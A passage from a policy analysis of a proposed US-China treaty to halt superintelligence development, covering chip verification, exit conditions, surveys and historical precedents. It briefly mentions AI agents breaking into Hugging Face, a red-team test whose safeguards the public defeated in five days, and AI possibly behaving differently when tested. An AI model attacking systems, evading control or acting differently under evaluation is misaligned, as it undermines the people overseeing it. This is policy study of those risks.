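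If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". The draft says these actions may have to be pre-emptive and justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an attack that hasn't begun. Destroying a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war, so the threat of such action is more believable against a small country than against either of the treaty's two leaders.

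### What inspectors could verify now

| Question for inspectors | Prospects with present methods |
|---|---|
| Is there a site with 100,000 H100s or more? | Its size and power use make it hard to hide |
| Is there a site with about 10,000? | Intelligence agencies can probably find it |
| Is there a site with about 1,000? | Uncertain |
| Is there a site with fewer than 100? | Difficult |
| Is a declared facility training a new model? | Feasible with people on site, or with network cables too slow for training |
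| Is an existing model doing forbidden research? | Unclear, and harder as models improve |
| Are a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers? | Very difficult |

The treaty's limit of 16 chips is far below the size of cluster that intelligence agencies can reliably detect. At the same speed as before, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which California's law begins to apply. A low ceiling therefore gives inspectors time to find a hidden cluster before it can train anything much larger than today's models. Workers at the secret site might also report it, and the draft offers them protection and asylum.

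Chips that report their own use could eventually replace many inspectors. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a version good enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues found little progress a year later.

The draft's most obvious weakness is that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and at first those two countries are its only members. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

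Both governments would also receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, which could include copies of each other's monitored models. Armstrong and colleagues' finding suggests this sharing could make competition worse, particularly if the limits were later loosened. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a training run broke the rules, not how good the model was.

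### Objections to a halt, and the replies

One objection to waiting is that less careful developers would gain the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a 2025 warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that an American halt could last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without the rest of the world might last a couple of years. The objection is strong against a halt by one country but weak against an agreement that binds both.

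Russell adds that a system nobody can control is a danger to everyone, whichever country builds it. He told NDTV that governments have cooperated against such a danger before, when they banned CFCs, the refrigeration gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The precedent is encouraging, but CFCs were fairly easy to ban because manufacturers found substitutes and armed forces did not see the gases as a way to win wars.

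Nuclear treaties are a closer comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, yet their 1991 START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built bombs, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. That record is respectable for nuclear weapons, but it would not be good enough for superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a single one could kill everyone.

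Any fixed limit on computing power, including the treaty's, would weaken if training came to need less of it. If the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after three years the 1,000 hidden chips could do in six weeks what now takes them more than three years. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to less than one, which would mean inspecting people's homes.

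They reply that the treaty should restrict research that makes training cheaper. It would restrict work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose systems, methods that spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes such as drug discovery. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

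Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The restrictions would probably slow progress considerably, because most researchers obey the law and need salaries, laboratories and journals, but someone could still find a cheaper method. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail this way and dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

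The last objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. They would track chips, question scientists and decide which ideas people may publish, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave unrivalled power in the hands of between one and ten people. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for everyone else it weighs a certain harm against a speculative one. Narrow legal definitions and courts that can overrule the inspectors would reduce the harm from the treaty's powers in democracies, but would do little in China.

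Established companies would also gain something, because they could keep selling models trained before the treaty while newcomers could not legally train competitors. But established companies could not train better models either, and anyone could use the older models whose weights developers have already released. Competition would probably shift to price and to products built on existing models. If a few companies still kept prices high, governments could regulate them as they do other monopolies.

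### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the idea of a joint slowdown reached the heads of the largest AI companies. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at these companies had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning of an enormous risk to humanity. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

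Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Trump dismissed the need for guardrails.

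These replies resemble the middle column of the payoff table. Amodei and Altman may sincerely want everyone to slow down, yet keep building as long as they doubt that the others will slow down. Public agreement doesn't remove that doubt, because companies can agree publicly without giving anything up. Outside evaluators could do more to reduce it if they were free to tell rival companies that a training run had been delayed. None of the September commitments limited how much computing power anyone could use. Companies that coordinate the pace on their own also risk breaking American competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so they would need the government's help.

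Russell complained to NDTV that governments were giving AI companies tax breaks when the companies were in effect warning that their plans might kill everyone and asking to be stopped.

Meta's own leaders were divided. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called for researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But President Trump, a Republican, had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that month, though he added that it had some bad elements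 and that "we have to watch it".

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they would hold a dialogue, which the White House expected to meet by November. Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

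Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

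Xi's phrase is close to Russell's control condition, but it commits nobody to anything. The military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and both countries could honour it while racing to build AGI. The incident channel is more useful. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly, which could stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. Scher and colleagues' timetable begins with modest steps like this and adds binding limits later, as nuclear arms control did.

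Chips are the main obstacle to further progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China remained divided over AI chips and export controls. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, although it has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200.

These controls both help and hurt the chances of a joint halt. They slow Chinese developers, which gives American ones more time to spend on safety. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country further behind has more to gain from racing while the leader pauses. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and a treaty would be harder to verify if inspectors had to follow two separate supply chains. An American government that wanted China to stop could offer to relax the controls in exchange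 for inspections, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty get access to civilian nuclear technology. After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

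## Deciding when the restriction may be lifted

If the United States and China did agree to stop, they would also have to decide when to start again. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone lifts the prohibition, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether either exists.

In a 2026 paper on this problem, Finke calls such a requirement a relaxation condition, because meeting it loosens or ends a restriction. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would raise the limit in steps, so they would face a series of fairly small decisions instead of one very large one.

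### What makes a good exit rule

Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, and tentatively ranks them in this order:

1. Accuracy: the rule should loosen the restriction only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy its wording.
2. Sovereignty: each government should keep some way out in case it changes its mind about AI. A government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.
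3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: governments have more confidence in arrangements that have worked in earlier treaties.

Conditions for lifting the restriction that track safety more accurately are often harder to verify. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but the date is no evidence of safety. Progress in safety research is much better evidence, but governments may disagree about whether it has happened.

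The ranking assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke defends this assumption by pointing out that many leading figures in American and Chinese AI signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk. But few of those people run governments, and a less fearful government would probably care more about its sovereignty.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
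|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the restriction has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
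| Conditions that members write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements, and some are doubtful. His table rates the precedent for having no exit as "medium", but his text calls it low. His "medium" for the accuracy of an incident-free record also looks generous, since he admits that good behaviour by restricted systems may reveal little about unrestricted ones. Someone who wanted the restriction to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious people.

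Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness, gets the best rating for accuracy. The members might appoint a council of experts to judge it. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the restriction, and recommend lifting the restriction once keeping it made little difference to that chance. But governments might not accept the recommendation, because they could be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than extinction.

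A council could instead have a list of specific problems and check proposed solutions to them, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Such solutions would be easier to verify, but nobody has a list of problems whose solution would make AGI safe. Finke says none of his own examples would be enough by itself.

One of those examples shows how a precise condition can fail. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. They got some harmful answers, but no tester got all ten. When the public was invited to try, several people got all ten within five days. The system would have met a treaty condition that required only that no tester defeat every safeguard in 3,000 hours, even though people could defeat them all.

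### What earlier treaties offer

Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. Most instead set a time limit or let a country withdraw. The START I nuclear treaty, for instance, was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences, which had not been the treaty's purpose.

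This gap is understandable, because nobody who negotiated a nuclear treaty expected research to make the weapons safe. Russell's proposal, by contrast, makes sense only if research can eventually make AGI safe. The treaties therefore offer experience with withdrawal and renewal, but very little with deciding that a danger has passed.

The Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer, comes closest to what Finke wants. Its members agreed to study the problem before they knew which limits to set, and the Montreal Protocol supplied the limits two years later. He would reverse this order for AI by setting the limits immediately and working out the exit conditions afterwards. In his recommended agreement:

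- The restriction lasts five years, and during that time a new organisation proposes relaxation conditions.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
- If the members can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A member can withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

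The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a very large training run, it would still need a data centre to house them, and the fastest builders have taken about four months to build one that size. Members could use that time to protect their lead. But they would also get only four months' warning if the United States or China decided to leave. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

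### Applying the criteria to the *Statement*

The two requirements in the *Statement on Superintelligence* do rather differently on these criteria.

| Criterion | Broad scientific consensus | Strong public buy-in |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fairly high if the experts are independent and have good evidence | Low as a measure of safety, high as a measure of consent |
| Sovereignty | Low if the experts' verdict binds governments | High if each country holds its own vote |
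| Verifiability | Low until someone decides which experts count and how many must agree | High for a referendum, lower for opinion polls |
| Precedent | Expert panels advise members of the Montreal Protocol, who make the decisions | Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants in 1990 and rejected another in 2003 |

The choice of experts could decide the result. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. A government could therefore get the verdict it preferred by choosing the panel. That would be harder if the treaty fixed the panel's membership, its question and the required majority years in advance.

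### What researchers think of a halt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers about something close to Russell's proposal in a survey that received 475 replies. It published the results in March 2025, in a report by a panel of 24 researchers that included Russell. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 per cent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place.

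RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the proposal more strictly, as halting AGI research until there are methods for *fully* controlling the systems. It adds that the majority either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. The difference in wording matters because "safety mechanisms" could mean ordinary safeguards, which some developers would claim to have already, while full control is close to Russell's condition. If the 70 per cent includes people who thought a halt unenforceable, some of them might support one that governments could verify.

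The 70 per cent figure is also based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered on AGI was in that range, the figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

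Even so, this is awkward for Russell, because it suggests that most of his colleagues rejected his condition when asked about it. They were still cautious about AGI. The Decoder reports that 82 per cent thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control, and 77 per cent prioritised AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. About three-quarters also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which gave them little reason to want an immediate halt. The survey came before the break-ins of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

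In another survey of AI researchers, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent wanted it to be (Tech Brew, 2025). This doesn't contradict the 70 per cent figure, because researchers can want a slower pace and still oppose a halt.

None of these results is close to the consensus that the *Statement* requires. Researchers who oppose a halt do not necessarily believe that anyone knows how to control AGI. They may think that AGI is far away, that a halt would fail, or that research is the best way to learn about control. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on which safety methods look promising would produce contradictory answers, with no clear majority. He thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

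Under the *Statement*, this disagreement would keep the prohibition in place. Its opponents can reasonably complain that 30 per cent of researchers could then block the other 70 per cent. Supporters would answer that a new aircraft would also be grounded if a large minority of engineers had doubts about it.

### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In the press release for the *Statement*, Hardin reports that 64 per cent wanted developers to hold off on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and controllable.

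The 64 per cent figure combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Only the second group chose the conditional prohibition that Russell supports.

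The press release also quotes Max Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who supported the current, unregulated development. That counts everyone who didn't choose this option as an opponent of racing, which is more than the answers show.

These answers suggest that the *Statement*'s two requirements are linked. If scientists reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe, the 34 per cent would presumably drop their objection, but the 30 per cent might not, in which case support could rise to 70 per cent at most. Whether that counts as "strong" public buy-in is unclear, because the *Statement* gives no figure.

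Poll results depend heavily on wording. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes an earlier poll in which 63 per cent wanted a law to stop superintelligent AI from ever being achieved, about twice the share who chose "never" in 2025. The 2025 poll also offered a conditional answer, which probably explains much of the difference. In 2023, support for a pause on AI research ranged from 51 to 61 per cent, depending on the poll and its wording. A referendum on a published plan would partly avoid this problem, because voters would at least know what they were approving.

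The Future of Life Institute's fuller analysis (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, though a majority expected superhuman AI to be developed anyway. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, so independent polls are a useful check. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), published in July, found that Americans had mixed views about what AI will mean, which falls well short of strong support for building superintelligence but is less hostile than the campaign's slogans.

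An agreement that covered NATO and China would need to consider public opinion outside the United States too, but Finke notes that data are sparse in most countries. The *Statement* doesn't say which public has to agree, and the Chinese government could simply announce that its citizens agree.

### The biologists who stopped and started again

Biologists have already halted a line of research because they feared its consequences, then resumed it under agreed rules. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved copying genes from tumour-causing and other animal viruses inside bacteria.

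No law required scientists to stop, but they seem to have done so. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, turned this approach into detailed rules for its grant holders.

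For some of the riskier experiments, the rules required scientists to use weakened bacteria, of which no more than one in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going in conditions meant to resemble the outside world. Biologists could test this in an ordinary flask, because a few drops of a bacterial culture contain more than 100 million cells. Russell's limit on extinction happens to use the same number, but it is far harder to test, because nobody can run 100 million independent trials of a year with AGI.

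The public had some say as well. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. This was a better test of consent than an opinion poll, because the residents heard the arguments before making their recommendation.

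Scientists kept collecting evidence after the halt. In a maximum-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

The precedent shows that scientists can stop before an accident and that a halt need not become permanent. But several things made it easier than a halt to AGI would be:

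- The letter could describe the forbidden experiments precisely, whereas Russell admits that nobody can yet say which AI systems might escape control.
- Genetic engineering was hardly a business yet. Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, was founded only in 1976.
- The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant, but the largest AI companies don't depend on government grants.
- A weakened bacterium was still useful for research. A developer who weakened an AGI enough to make it safe might remove the abilities that customers want.
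- Bacteria do not behave better when they are being tested.

The people who called the halt had the most to gain from ending it, since they wanted to do the experiments. Their decision turned out well, but the danger was smaller than many had feared. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a similar group would refuse to resume if the danger were real.

### Lifting too early and never lifting

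Commercial pressure will probably lead somebody to try to lift a restriction on AGI too early. In 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached a critical level of danger, and the company itself decided that its safeguards were good enough. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. If the treaty had a fixed end date, developers could also prepare larger training runs for the day it expired, and opponents of renewal would know when to lobby.

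Bostrom also worries about keeping the restriction too long. In 2023 he told the website UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. If AGI could prevent most deaths from disease and old age, a ban kept in place after the danger had passed would eventually lead to more deaths than any war has caused.

Whaling shows how a conditional halt can become permanent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990, using the best scientific advice. Its scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994 but has never used. Ending the halt takes three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling whether or not it threatened the whales' survival. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Many people consider the halt a great success,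 and those who think AGI should never exist would think the same of an AGI ban that outlasted its conditions.

A lot depends on what happens when members can't agree. NATO has 32 members, so with China the agreement would have 33. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing any proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all 33 accept is

0.9³³ ≈ 3 per cent.

If the decision must be unanimous, countries will probably fail to agree, so a restriction that needs renewing would lapse however dangerous AI still was, and one that stays until lifted would continue however safe AI had become. Requiring only a three-quarters majority raises the chance of agreement to more than 99 per cent, or to about 81 per cent if the majority must include both the United States and China.

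Finke's recommended agreement ends after five years unless its members agree on something else, so a few reluctant governments could let it lapse without any evidence that AI had become safer. He suggests letting a chosen group of members decide instead when unanimity looks unlikely. But an agreement that ends by default is still closer to a pause than to the conditional prohibition Russell proposes.

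| Exit rule | Protection against lifting too early | Protection against never lifting |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction ends on a fixed date unless every member renews it | Weak | Strong |
| The restriction continues until every member agrees to lift it | Strong | Weak |
| The restriction continues until three-quarters agree, including the United States and China | Fairly strong | Moderate |
| Members raise the limit one step at a time, after a safety case for each step | Makes each mistake smaller | Lets developers benefit from partial progress |
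| The old limit returns automatically after a serious incident | Stops further training, but can't undo the harm | Makes members more willing to try a step |

For someone who accepts Russell's argument, the best restriction is probably one that continues by default, takes a three-quarters vote to relax, and is lifted in small steps. Lifting it too early could be irreversible, while members can correct an overlong restriction at the next vote. To avoid the Whaling Commission's problem, they could write the test for each step into the treaty at the start, and require anyone who votes against a system that has passed to explain which part of the evidence is wrong. A government that opposed AGI on principle could still invent a reason, but would have to defend it in public.

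The more often an expert council votes, the more likely it is to approve an unsafe system at some point. If it has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving one at each review, and it holds two reviews a year, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With one review a year, it is about 18 per cent. Requiring substantial new evidence before anyone may apply again would give the council fewer chances to make this mistake.

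The hardest case is when safety research stalls. Bostrom's reasoning implies that people alive now should then want to go ahead, because more of them would die waiting and the delay would no longer reduce the risk. Russell's implies that developers should keep waiting, because they still haven't shown that people would keep control. No voting rule can settle that dispute, so the members would need to decide before signing whether a lack of progress was a reason to lift the restriction or to keep it.

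The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a useful procedure for restoring sanctions that had been lifted. If one of the parties complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a country friendly to Iran couldn't block their return with its veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. An AI treaty could use a similar one to restore its previous computing limit after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. That would prevent the next training run, but it would not delete a dangerous model that somebody had already trained and copied.
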